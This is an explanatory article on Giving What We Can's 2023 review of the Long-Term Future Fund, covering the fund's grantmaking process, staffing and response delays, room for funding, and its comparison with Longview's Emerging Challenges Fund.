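# Giving What We Can's 2023 review and recommendation of the Long-Term Future Fund

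## The Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can before the review

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made fairly small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, for work on threats to humanity's long-run future, above all those from advanced artificial intelligence. In November 2023 Giving What We Can (GWWC), an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities and advises them where to give it, published a review of the fund and recommended it to donors. Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, replaced the LTFF in August 2026, according to GWWC's *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

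Donors who have no time to investigate charities can rely on what GWWC calls evaluators. These include researchers who publish lists of recommended charities and grantmakers such as the LTFF, which collect donors' money and choose the recipients. The LTFF was one of several funds run by EA Funds, and it focused on what GWWC calls global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, for instance from advanced AI or a pandemic. GWWC notes that some donors to this field want to prevent human extinction for the sake of future generations, while others think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely enough that preventing one is the best way to help people already alive.

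To judge a fund of this kind, donors need to consider its marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good that the next donated dollar does. This can be much less than the average dollar has done, because a sensible grantmaker funds its best options first. In August 2023, two of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, illustrated the gap with invented but representative grants in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* With only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund might still pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail. With $10 million, it might also fund a $2,000 travel grant for a student presenting a paper that the managers did not think especially important. Zhang and Parikh wrote partly to keep donors from picturing the first grant when their money would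 pay for the second.

A grant's counterfactual is what would have happened without it. Suppose the LTFF pays a researcher $50,000, and another foundation would have paid the same amount if the LTFF had refused. The grant then funds no extra research from that person, but it leaves the other foundation with $50,000 to spend elsewhere. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, GWWC's companion review of another fund in the same field, points out that such a grant can still be the right one, as long as the other foundation spends its money well.

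### What the fund paid for

The fund's stated aim was to improve the long-term trajectory of civilisation by addressing GCRs, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics" (Zhang, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*). The fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, according to its spending report for that period, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). One of the largest, $316,000, went to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with experienced mentors. Another $200,000 supported three engineers while they built Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that runs on play money. Smaller grants included $1,500 to send one researcher to a symposium on AI safety and $3,000 to keep a copy of a dataset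 of alignment research in an Arctic archive for five years.

Applicants needed some evidence of the skills their plan required, from past work, credentials or a remarkable application. They did not need to share the fund's long-term outlook. The fund would pay for projects that might themselves reduce a catastrophic risk, and also for online courses, conferences or a few months of study that could make someone more useful later. Many of its grants therefore went to people who were early in their careers or changing careers, and most of the expected benefit often came from what they might do afterwards rather than from their work during the grant.

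Pay was a recurring difficulty because many of these applicants could have earned far more in the technology industry. A common rule of thumb, especially for people without a track record, was to offer about 70% of what the manager expected the applicant to earn for similar work in industry. The chair of the fund and Parikh, the director of EA Funds, then reviewed the amount. Parikh defended the rule as a compromise, arguing that lower stipends would push capable people back into industry and higher ones would attract people who were mainly after the money.

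### From application to grant

By 2023 anyone could apply at any time through a single online form. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who read it closely and might interview the applicant, contact references or consult an outside expert. The investigator wrote a short summary and scored the application between −5 and +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 that August, when donations had run short.

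If an application's investigator scored it 4 and two colleagues scored it 2 and 2.5, its average would be 2.83. The same application would have received a grant in spring 2023 but missed the higher funding bar in August.

When scoring applications, fund managers mostly tried to judge how likely each one was to reach the funding bar. They did not try to estimate how much good each dollar would do, and they spent little effort on exact scores for proposals that were clearly above or below the bar. So a 4 did not mean twice the value of a 2, and outsiders could not infer marginal cost-effectiveness from the scores.

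It is also a little unclear how many people assessed each application. According to one answer in the question session that Zhang hosted in September 2023, two or three people usually rated each application, with more for large, risky or borderline cases. According to another, the vast majority of grants were each handled by one manager and then sanity-checked by the chair. The two answers are consistent if the second rater was usually the chair. Either way, much depended on the investigator. Earlier managers had worked more collectively. In spring 2019, they decided a whole round through independent voting and discussion towards consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

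Two write-ups by Oliver Habryka, a long-serving manager, illustrate the fund's reasoning. Habryka approved $220,000 for a year of work by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner despite disagreeing quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research. Habryka thought the research was worth encouraging because Turner had done good work within that direction and had produced more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka also approved $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a highly mathematical approach to alignment, after engaging little with the central ideas and finding nobody who could explain them simply. That decision rested on good references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. Both write-ups are candid, and they show how much a decision could depend on one manager's impression of a person in a field where results take years to arrive.

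### Growth on part-time labour

When Asya Bergal joined as a manager in June 2020, the LTFF had five managers and held three application rounds a year. It received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with an always-open application form. She reasoned that this would bring in good projects that other funders would never see because of their deadlines and narrower remits. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

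Applications had quadrupled and the number of grants had grown nearly eightfold, so the share of successful applications rose from about 16% to 30%. Increased funding explains at least part of this rise. Bergal reported in *Long-Term Future Fund* that at the end of 2021 the fund secured $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on the long-term future. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to such work, collapsed. The managers then raised their bar for grants, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. The fund still received about 90 applications a month in early 2023, up from 35 a month in late 2021.

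The workforce did not grow to match. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. One manager put the total at about 1.5 full-time equivalents for about 250 grants a year. Assuming a working year of 1,900 hours, that comes to a little over three hours for each of the 878 applications, and those hours also had to cover the managers' other work for the fund. Helen Toner and Matt Wage, the previous chair, left. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined as permanent managers but later left too, generally to put their main work first. Temporary guest managers filled some of the gaps. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, became a bottleneck because new managers' work needed more checking and most applications had only one other reader. The managers also discussed less with each other, and Bergal said the fund had turned into a "solitary grantmaking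 machine".

The main effect on applicants was delay. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median response time was 29 days, but the average was closer to two months, and the fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. One critic in the September session argued that a fund unable to meet its own deadline was not managing the basics. Zhang largely agreed. Parikh disagreed and suspected that other funders in the field were no faster, and a fundraiser in the same discussion guessed that two months would be faster than most charitable foundations. Donors had less to read because Bergal had chosen to publish less reasoning in order to make more grants. To keep up with applications, Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on grants, and had also let grantees opt out of public reporting.

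Bergal planned to leave by the end of October 2023, and that month the fund advertised for its first full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) acknowledges "significant strategic confusion" at the fund. The managers disagreed about whether to concentrate more on AI, whether to oppose the big AI companies more openly, and how much independent research was worth compared with established organisations.

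They also disagreed about whom to recruit. Zhang wanted a chair with deep technical knowledge of alignment, so that people who did not understand the research would not steer it. Bergal doubted that good researchers should give up time for grantmaking. A former manager thought the fund should accept less expertise from people who could work more hours, and worried about part-time grantmakers moving money mainly within their own social circles, with little supervision. The search was still open on 21 November.

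### The trusted evaluators

Giving What We Can closed its own research department around 2016, and by 2022 it relied on other organisations to find good charities. That November it named five "trusted evaluators": GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and EA Funds. It used their work to compile a list of 12 "top-rated" funds and 14 "top-rated" charities, which it promoted on a donation platform that had belonged to EA Funds.

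GWWC had not checked the five in any depth. It had picked them based on their reputation and whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors, and its researchers called the choice a subjective impression. GWWC and EA Funds were both part of the same charity, Effective Ventures, a conflict of interest that GWWC disclosed on its page about the evaluators. In 2022 GWWC had also started its own fund for the long-term future and asked Longview to choose the grants. Townsend describes that fund as a complement to the LTFF, meant for donors who preferred larger projects that were easier to understand.

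GWWC borrowed recommendations from other evaluators, listing the Against Malaria Foundation because GiveWell did and the Humane League because Animal Charity Evaluators did. *GWWC's handling of conflicting funding bars* points out a practical weakness in this approach, which was that two evaluators in the same field could apply quite different standards. GiveWell wanted a charity to do about ten times as much good as giving cash to very poor people, and Founders Pledge had a lower bar. One charity, Suvita, became "top-rated" after a Founders Pledge fund gave it $50,000, and the public case that GWWC linked to was a single paragraph. A fuller write-up existed, but donors had no obvious way to find it. A paragraph may be enough for a $50,000 grant, but it is weak support for telling the public that a charity is among the best.

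On 24 November 2022, Hoeijmakers and Townsend (2022) announced in *Evaluating the evaluators* that GWWC would change course from 2023 by examining evaluators' methods, publishing what it found and promoting the recommendations of those that met its standard. They counted more than 40 organisations and projects in the public part of effective giving. Over 25 of these only raised money and had no researchers, so they relied on recommendations from others, mostly GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. Fundraisers and donors had little basis for choosing among evaluators beyond reputation, personal trust and habit. GWWC later added that outside scrutiny would give evaluators useful feedback and a better incentive to do good work.

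Hendrik Broering, a reader of the announcement, asked who would evaluate an organisation that evaluates evaluators. Hoeijmakers replied that each layer of evaluation has to be useful enough to justify adding it. Broering's objection would also count against having any charity evaluators, Hoeijmakers argued, since charities already report on themselves, yet that first layer is clearly worth having. A second layer had become useful too because several evaluators were now competing for donors' trust, but a third would have almost nothing to examine. Giving What We Can's *Frequently Asked Question* page on the subject says that any organisation that passes on some evaluators' recommendations and leaves out others' has already judged those evaluators, whether or not it explains how.

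The reply to Broering is a sound argument for doing the work, but it doesn't establish how useful a check by a small team is. GWWC's research team had two members in November 2022, and Hoeijmakers and Townsend warned that in the first year they might not manage the full "quality check" they had in mind.

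## How the review was done and what standard it applied

For its first round of reviews, in 2023, GWWC picked two evaluators each in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of GCRs. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the research team wanted to compare evaluators where it could, and preferred to examine a few carefully rather than cover many. It gave priority to organisations from its old list of trusted evaluators and to those its donors already supported most, and the LTFF met both criteria.

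GWWC also surveyed 16 organisations that raise money for effective charities, and they too preferred a small number of careful reviews. GWWC asked them which evaluator they did not yet rely on but would consider relying on after a favourable review. Townsend reports that six named Longview, and that only the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that measures benefits in wellbeing, got more votes. The survey explains the choice of Longview better than the choice of the LTFF, because a fundraiser that already relied on the LTFF had no reason to name it.

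In late November 2023 the team took questions on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. One reader asked why it had chosen these two funds over Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, a direct competitor. GWWC replied that its donors had so far given the most to the LTFF, so more was at stake there, and that other fundraisers had asked about Longview. This was a sensible way to ration a small team's time, but it meant that a fund's existing popularity helped decide whether GWWC could recommend it. Some of the LTFF's popularity may have come from GWWC's earlier endorsement of EA Funds.

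### From starting questions to a decision

Each review began with a long list of general questions, which Townsend prints in an appendix to the Longview report. A few concern an evaluator's values, such as whose interests it counts. Most concern the quality of its work: whether it has a clear bar for funding, how much staff time each step takes, how many candidates drop out at each stage, how past recommendations turned out, and whether any staff have a reason to favour particular recipients. GWWC did not expect to answer every question, but used the list to work out what information to request.

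Once the information arrived, the researchers tried to identify what they called cruxes, the questions whose answers would settle whether GWWC should rely on the evaluator. For the Animal Welfare Fund, which EA Funds ran alongside the LTFF, one crux was whether the fund's reviewing and grading seemed to track marginal cost-effectiveness. The researchers sent the evaluator their cruxes and more specific questions, and sometimes changed the cruxes after hearing back. They then investigated, asked further questions and shared their provisional thinking until they felt they could justify a decision.

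Giving What We Can aimed for usefulness, transparency and justifiability "rather than comprehensiveness and procedural uniformity", so the team asked somewhat different questions in each review and could stop whenever it had enough information. It abandoned the Happier Lives Institute review because finishing it didn't seem worth the resources. This flexibility suited a team of two, but it made results harder to compare across causes, because two funds could both pass after answering quite different questions.

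GWWC spent about 10 researcher-days on the average organisation, and planning, internal discussion and correspondence took a large part of that. GWWC does not say how much time was left for direct evaluation. If it was half, or five eight-hour days, researchers spending one hour per grant could cover 40 grants, about 15% of the 263 that the LTFF made in the year to March 2023, and would have no time for anything else. Townsend described the Longview review, which had the same time budget, as a minimum viable product and warned that readers would have to trust GWWC's judgement "to a significant extent".

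### No clearly better alternative

GWWC originally planned to ask whether an evaluator "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities" under some sufficiently plausible worldview, by which GWWC means a donor's values and starting assumptions. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard, taken literally.

GWWC accepted that it had been using "most cost-effective" in a confusing way. Townsend explains in a footnote that GWWC had meant roughly that, among the options it had evaluated, "there is no clear superior alternative that seems more cost-effective, ex-ante". Ex ante means judged by expected results, before the actual results are known. GWWC found this wording cumbersome, so in the published reports it refers more loosely to evaluators "best able to help donors maximise their impact".

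The clarified test is much easier to pass than the original wording suggests. A fund fails only if GWWC has evaluated another fund and found it clearly better. GWWC had evaluated two funds working on global catastrophic risks and could not tell which would make better use of an extra dollar, so neither ruled out the other. The result would have been the same whether both funds were excellent or both were mediocre.

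Donors also had few options in the wider field. Townsend lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, but as far as GWWC knew, ordinary donors could give only through Manifund, a project-funding platform with no expert evaluators of its own. Founders Pledge's fund was the obvious missing competitor.

GWWC applied the same test in animal welfare and turned down Movement Grants, a programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators, because it did slightly worse than the Animal Welfare Fund on several indirect signs of marginal cost-effectiveness. GWWC said in its announcement of the results that it might have recommended Movement Grants if the Animal Welfare Fund had not been available.

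In the question session, *AMA*, by Hoeijmakers, Giving What We Can and colleagues (2023), a forum user called Jason noted that some evaluators look for the single best use of a donation, while others list a range of good charities and leave the choice to donors. Jason asked whether GWWC was judging them all by the more demanding aim. Townsend said it was fair to describe GWWC as looking for the best recommendations, which is different from looking for the best evaluators. An evaluator's recommendations might be the best available "even if we weren't particularly impressed by the quality of the work". Townsend said that if a cause had only one evaluator, for example, that evaluator could pass as long as some sufficiently plausible worldview made its recommendations a better choice than those of the best evaluator in another cause.

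As an invented example, suppose a donor believes that a well-spent dollar does 100 units of good in AI safety and 10 in global health. An AI safety fund that wastes 70% of its money still does 30 units of good per dollar. If it is the only AI safety fund, this donor should choose it over the best health charity, and it passes. Another donor, who thinks a well-spent AI safety dollar does 20 units of good, would get only 6 from the same fund with the same waste, and should give to health instead.

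The advice to the first donor is correct, and it would be odd to send that person's money to a cause they think matters far less. But the result depends heavily on which worldviews count as plausible. When another forum user, Vasco Grilo, asked who decides that, Townsend conceded that GWWC had no strong justification. The research team made a subjective judgement, informed by other organisations' work on which causes matter most. The LTFF's position was close to the one Townsend imagined, except that it had one evaluated rival.

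### The limits GWWC admitted

In its report on the LTFF, GWWC acknowledges conflicts of interest, limited access to information, a lack of direct expertise and the general difficulty of judging this kind of grant. The forum user huw later quoted the passage in the comments on *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, 2024).

One conflict of interest was that GWWC shared a legal parent, Effective Ventures, with EA Funds and Longview. The first round covered three funds under that parent (the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and Longview's fund), and GWWC recommended all three. Of the three outside evaluators, GiveWell passed, Animal Charity Evaluators did not, and the review of the Happier Lives Institute went unfinished. A donor would want to know about this pattern, though six cases are far too few to show bias, and GWWC published criticisms of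 each fund it recommended.

GWWC thought that some conflicts were nearly unavoidable in such a small field, and that these did not fundamentally undermine its position as a reviewer. It had started Longview's fund, and it reduced that conflict partway through the review by giving up its role in the fund's communications. The research team had no comparable remedy for the legal tie to EA Funds. The trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity decided that same month to turn all their sponsored projects into independent organisations, but they expected this to take one to two years, according to EV UK's accounts (2024).

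Access was limited partly because the LTFF had not set itself up for outside evaluation. Townsend and Hoeijmakers both had some experience of grantmaking on GCRs but no deep knowledge of the whole subject. GWWC tried to compensate by focusing on aspects of grantmaking that an informed outsider can judge, such as whether a fund replies on time and whether its managers write down their reasons. It is much harder to tell whether a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research was worth $220,000, and Townsend notes that experts in the field often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm.

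GWWC also asked outsiders to comment on its drafts. Three people reviewed the Longview report, two of them from Founders Pledge, which runs a competing fund that GWWC had not examined. Townsend regretted not bringing in experts earlier. The following year, GWWC began sending its cruxes to subject experts as well as to the evaluators, according to *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*.

In 2023, GWWC said it aimed to review Founders Pledge's GCR fund the next year, but its 2024 round covered no GCR funds. So a year later, its claim that it knew of no clearly better option still rested on the same comparison between two funds.

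### The dispute over a shared label

On 3 December 2024 huw complained about how GWWC presented its recommendations. Huw had assumed that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell, partly because GWWC usually recommended its GCR funds alongside its health and animal funds. Huw no longer thought so after reading the reports and looking into the LTFF's grants, and linked to a critique of past grants, which included $100,000 for a video game. Huw suspected that standards varied between causes, that looser standards might bring more risk of waste or even fraud, and that donors would struggle to notice the difference.

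Huw drew a comparison with Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which GWWC had just declined to recommend. That fund's stated bar was ten times the good done by giving cash to poor people, and GWWC checked the rough calculations behind three of its grants. The estimate for one grant was 42 times cash, but it fell to 12 after a later re-evaluation revealed an extra zero. Another calculation applied an effect on older children to a death rate that included infants, which overstated the benefit by about 50%. Correcting this error put the grant below the bar. The third calculation assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, which GWWC thought was poorly justified. About six months later, Founders Pledge used 25%, which would also have put the original grant below the bar.

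The LTFF could not have failed in this way, because its managers' scores did not measure good done per dollar and there was no multiple of cash for GWWC to recalculate. That does not make the scores more accurate. To illustrate the problem with rough estimates, Jason imagined 100 grants that are all worth about 10 units, and a hurried funder whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. If the funder can afford 16 grants, it picks the 16 it overestimates most and believes that each is worth about 13 units or more. Jason had calculations like Founders Pledge's in mind, but the same thing can happen to any fund that approves its highest-scoring applications after a quick look.

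GWWC also counted it against the Founders Pledge fund that the senior researcher in charge had recently left, though the LTFF was also losing its chair when GWWC recommended it.

The two decisions differed mostly because of where the burden of proof lay. In its 2024 reports, GWWC said that in causes where it already relied on an evaluator, it would compare any new evaluator with the existing one. In other causes, an evaluator only had to be plausibly recommending some of the best options for its worldview. Founders Pledge therefore had to show that it was competitive with GiveWell. GWWC stressed that it had not found Founders Pledge's fund to be worse and thought it might even be as good, but it could not justify saying that it was, so it left the fund off its list. GWWC was just as unsure how the LTFF compared with Longview's fund, but it recommended both.

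Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's research director and one of the reviewers of the Longview report, doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass in global health. Aidan Whitfield of GWWC disagreed. He said rough calculations were acceptable if they used cautious assumptions, and that his concern was how often GWWC had found problems in only three checks. Rosie Bettle, who used to run the fund, argued that a small grant should need less evidence than one worth millions. Whitfield replied that saving researchers' time was not in itself a reason to recommend small grants over large ones. If he is right, saving time is not in itself a reason to favour the LTFF's small, quickly assessed grants either.

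Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied to huw that GWWC aimed to help donors do the most good they could expect to do given their own worldview, which could differ from sending them to the most thoroughly vetted fund. Townsend thought someone who took the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously would probably still want to give to the LTFF even if its evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. Townsend also pointed out that GWWC already said on its website that the quality of its recommendations was inconsistent across causes.

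This is a good defence of recommending the LTFF, but huw's complaint was mainly about what donors took the recommendation to mean. The disclosure Townsend cited helps only a little, because it is on a page about methods and uses animal welfare as its example of a less developed field, without mentioning GCRs. Huw replied that GWWC might be assuming too much about how people read its recommendations, and Townsend agreed that this was probably where they differed. Townsend saw no easy fix and worried that warning labels could leave people with too negative an impression.

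Huw then suggested a small label beside the riskier options, with a link to an explanation like Townsend's. That seems reasonable, and the label need not be a warning. GWWC could have written that the LTFF was one of two funds it had reviewed in the field, and that it had less evidence for this recommendation than for GiveWell's. Nobody in the exchange knew how many donors shared huw's misunderstanding, but correcting it would have taken a sentence or two.

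Another commenter, Elliot Davies, worried that evaluation would become increasingly rigorous in global health and animal welfare while work on the long-term future fell behind. Whitfield accepted that quality might differ between causes but thought GWWC's reviews raised standards in all of them, because an evaluator that didn't improve could lose its recommendation to another in the same field that did. That pressure works only if GWWC keeps reviewing the field, but one of its criteria for choosing whom to review in 2024 was how likely it was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available, which favours causes where the evidence is easier to check.

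## What the review found about the fund's grantmaking

GWWC gave three reasons for recommending the LTFF. The fund had high-quality applicants and "a good basic process" for choosing among them, it had significant room for more funding, and GWWC knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. GWWC also wanted the fund to keep better records of its reasoning and answer applicants faster. GWWC put its detailed evidence in a separate document, and what follows is based on its public summary and Townsend's companion report about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF).

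### The applicants and the process

Most of the public evidence that the applicants were good comes from the people who chose among them. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, a much higher proportion than the fund could then afford. Habryka thought highly of applications from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun there. Both comments appeared in an appeal for donations that Zhang posted under the forum name Linch (2023), and managers asking for money have a reason to praise the work it would fund. Habryka's praise is a bit more convincing because he also admitted to "a bunch of reservations" about the fund.

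"Good basic process" is modest praise, and probably about right. Townsend says scores and funding bars like the LTFF's help keep decisions consistent, and notes that Longview used neither. But the LTFF's managers said that although they wanted to reduce the risk of pandemics, they had no technical expert in biosecurity and had to rely on outsiders for some decisions in that area. They also said they spent little time looking for promising projects that nobody had brought to them.

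### How much more money the fund could use

GWWC argued that new donations to the LTFF were more likely to be cost-effective because the fund had room for more funding. The fund's figures from that summer partly support this.

Zhang and Parikh thought the fund should ideally spend $1 million a month. For six months it would need $6.2 million, including $200,000 for running costs. They expected about $700,000 from individual donors without a special appeal. Open Philanthropy no longer guaranteed the fund a fixed amount, but had offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. With that match, the $700,000 would become $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. The fund therefore asked donors for another $2 million, or $2.7 million in all, of which only the first $1.75 million would be matched.

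By 13 September, about two months before GWWC published its recommendation, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. Matching raised this to $3.3 million, enough for the fund to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the period but could still make good use of more. It was still $2.9 million below its ideal budget.

A gap of that size shows that the fund could have spent more. The Long-Term Future Fund's invented examples help donors see what the extra money might have bought. With $1 million for six months, the fund might pay a machine learning researcher $120,000 to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, which means working out how a model produces its answers. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $7.5 million, it might give a computer science graduate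 $85,000 to move into a more theoretical kind of AI safety research, even though an earlier grant to the same person had produced no substantial results.

These examples suggest that quality declined gradually, with no obvious sharp drop before $5 million. They can't show how steep the decline was, because Zhang and Parikh drew applications at random from each group and blended them, and the scores didn't measure good done per dollar. In mid-September, Zhang estimated that the fund could afford everything in the $1 million group and about half of the $5 million group. Unless much changed by late November, donors who followed GWWC's advice were probably funding projects in the other half of the $5 million group.

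Habryka was more cautious about large sums. In the appeal, Habryka expected the next $1.3 million, including matching money, to pay for some of the best grants made during Habryka's time at the fund, but was "honestly unsure about the value of more than ~$2M". The fund had probably raised more than that by mid-September. Chan, however, thought it could use an extra $2 million to $3 million. Habryka also advised giving straight away rather than in December, because some projects could not wait and larger funders might have stepped in by then. GWWC was right that the fund had room for more money, but its recommendation came out after the most urgent need had passed.

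GWWC found that the fund had room for more money even though it was short of staff. Managers have to read applications whether or not they can afford to fund them. When more money arrives, they can lower the bar and accept proposals they have already assessed, which takes much less work than finding new ones.

### Written reasoning

GWWC asked the fund to improve "the quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". GWWC's summary gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems with diversity and quality were.

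When Giving What We Can announced its results on the EA Forum, one reader pointed out that the LTFF published its case for only a tiny minority of grants and hardly ever reported their outcomes. Townsend thought that what the fund did publish gave donors less information than the ECF's reports but was more even-handed. Longview's staff usually discussed the case against a grant internally, but the ECF's public reports, which GWWC had written, left it out. Townsend accepts much of the blame for this.

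Poor records also make a fund harder to evaluate. If a manager wrote only two lines about a grant, a reviewer cannot tell whether the manager considered the risks. This somewhat weakens GWWC's first reason, because GWWC was endorsing a selection process that the managers had only partly documented.

### Slow replies

The fund told applicants to expect an answer within eight weeks, and usually within four. Across more than 1,000 applications, the median response time was 29 days, roughly in line with the four-week estimate. But the average was about two months, so the slower half of applicants must have waited around three months on average, longer than the eight weeks they were told to expect.

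In the 2023 appeal, the managers said they wanted to cut the median response time to about two weeks and answer 95% of applications within four. At the time, they were answering only about half within four weeks.

The critic who complained about delays in the September question session asked only that the fund give accurate waiting times and offer applicants a new date when it missed the old one. Someone from the fund replied that applications had grown about fivefold in a year or two, so it was unfair to judge the fund on an unusual period. Another participant answered that this might excuse a few bad months, but after eight months or more a fund should have changed its systems.

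The fund already had automatic reminders of deadlines. Zhang thought managers missed deadlines partly out of habit, since those who had let one pass found it easier to ignore the next. Parikh reported that he and Zhang agreed on the need for more accurate estimates, but didn't think these would have increased the fund's impact by more than 10%. This plays down the problem too much, since even a 2% or 3% gain on a $12 million programme would be worth $240,000 to $360,000, a good return for the effort of sending some emails.

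### Was capacity the cause?

GWWC attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty maintaining and expanding its grantmaking capacity as applications rose. That explanation fits the fund's recent history and makes the problems look temporary. GWWC noted that the fund was already working on them.

The diagnosis is mostly right but a little generous. The missing write-ups were partly Bergal's choice, and telling applicants about a delay takes little time even at a busy fund.

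Money was probably not the main obstacle to hiring. EA Funds had recently paid out about $35 million in a year and spent around $700,000 on running costs, or 2% of that amount. Zhang suggested that the LTFF's donors should cover about $400,000 a year. Doubling that would have cost another $400,000, or roughly 3% of the $12 million the fund granted in 2022. The managers hoped to double their numbers, but they first had to find suitable people.

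### The comparison with Longview's fund

GWWC's third reason, the lack of a clearly better alternative, depended on how the LTFF compared with the ECF. The ECF put less emphasis on AI than the LTFF and usually funded larger organisations to run a particular project or hire staff. It also made fewer and bigger grants, so Longview had more time to investigate each one and explain its decision.

Townsend describes one of these investigations, into a project that another funder had referred to Longview. Longview's staff consulted that funder and two independent experts, collected references for the people involved, worked through the technical details, and considered what would happen without the grant. They made some of the money conditional on the first year's results. Townsend looked for serious gaps in the reasoning and found none, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the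 technical premises. The LTFF could hardly have done all this for its average grant of about $35,000.

Longview was less thorough in some other cases. One investigation barely discussed how large the grant should be, and staff did not always make forecasts or check them afterwards. Townsend had seen only one project that Longview considered in depth and then turned down, which is little evidence of how well it rejects weak proposals. Even so, Townsend concluded that the ECF's processes had less room for improvement than the LTFF's.

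GWWC still did not rank the ECF higher. Townsend says that better processes did not imply more cost-effective grants. There are good reasons why a more careful fund might do no more good per dollar.

Longview was choosing from a narrower field than the LTFF because the ECF required projects that ordinary donors could understand and tried to support several causes. Townsend accepts that both requirements could exclude some of the best options. For example, an excellent but unusual alignment research project might suit the LTFF but be impossible for the ECF to fund.

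Another is that the ECF was more likely to pay for something that Open Philanthropy or one of Longview's wealthy clients would have funded anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ECF's grants do 12 units of good per dollar and the LTFF's do 8. Other funders would have paid for 80% of the ECF's grants and 25% of the LTFF's, and they do 7 units of good per dollar with the money they save. A dollar to the ECF then achieves 8 units (20% of 12 plus 80% of 7) and a dollar to the LTFF achieves 7.75 (75% of 8 plus 25% of 7), so the ECF's advantage shrinks from 4 units per dollar to 0.25.

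Nobody knows the real numbers, and the LTFF's advantage on this point may have been small. In the 2023 appeal, its managers acknowledged that each grant they highlighted had a fairly high chance of being funded elsewhere in some form. Open Philanthropy also provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, and under that arrangement an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. The managers hoped the new matching arrangement would make this less likely.

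Townsend had once leaned slightly towards thinking that some of the LTFF's small grants might do more good than a typical ECF grant, but no longer thought so after studying both funds.

### What became of earlier grants

Following up on past grants would show more directly whether the LTFF's quick decisions worked. In 2021 Nuño Sempere tried this for two of the fund's early rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched Google, the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong for traces of each project, without contacting the recipients, and judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. Sempere covered 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out another five because of possible conflicts of interest.

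Six grants had gone better than expected and five about as well as expected. Three had disappointed, three had failed, and Sempere found very little information about the remaining six, which accounted for 36% of the money. So between 48% and 74% of the grants met or exceeded expectations, depending on how those six turned out. Sempere gave a lower success rate of 30% to 40% in the text and found it a little disappointing, but thought it might reflect a sensible amount of risk. One reader wondered instead whether so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious.

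One of the better results came from a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere could not tell whether any of those viewers went on to do useful work, which would matter most.

The review somewhat supports the fund's way of choosing people. Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others, and the fund's managers looked for such a record. But these were rough judgements about a small number of grants. The fund also worked quite differently in those years, so the results are weak evidence about the process GWWC examined.

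A 2022 grant turned out much worse. The fund awarded Lone Pine Games $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic reported in *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 forum post, that they could find no sign of the game. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic argued that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives and claimed to have found many other poor grants, but didn't list them.

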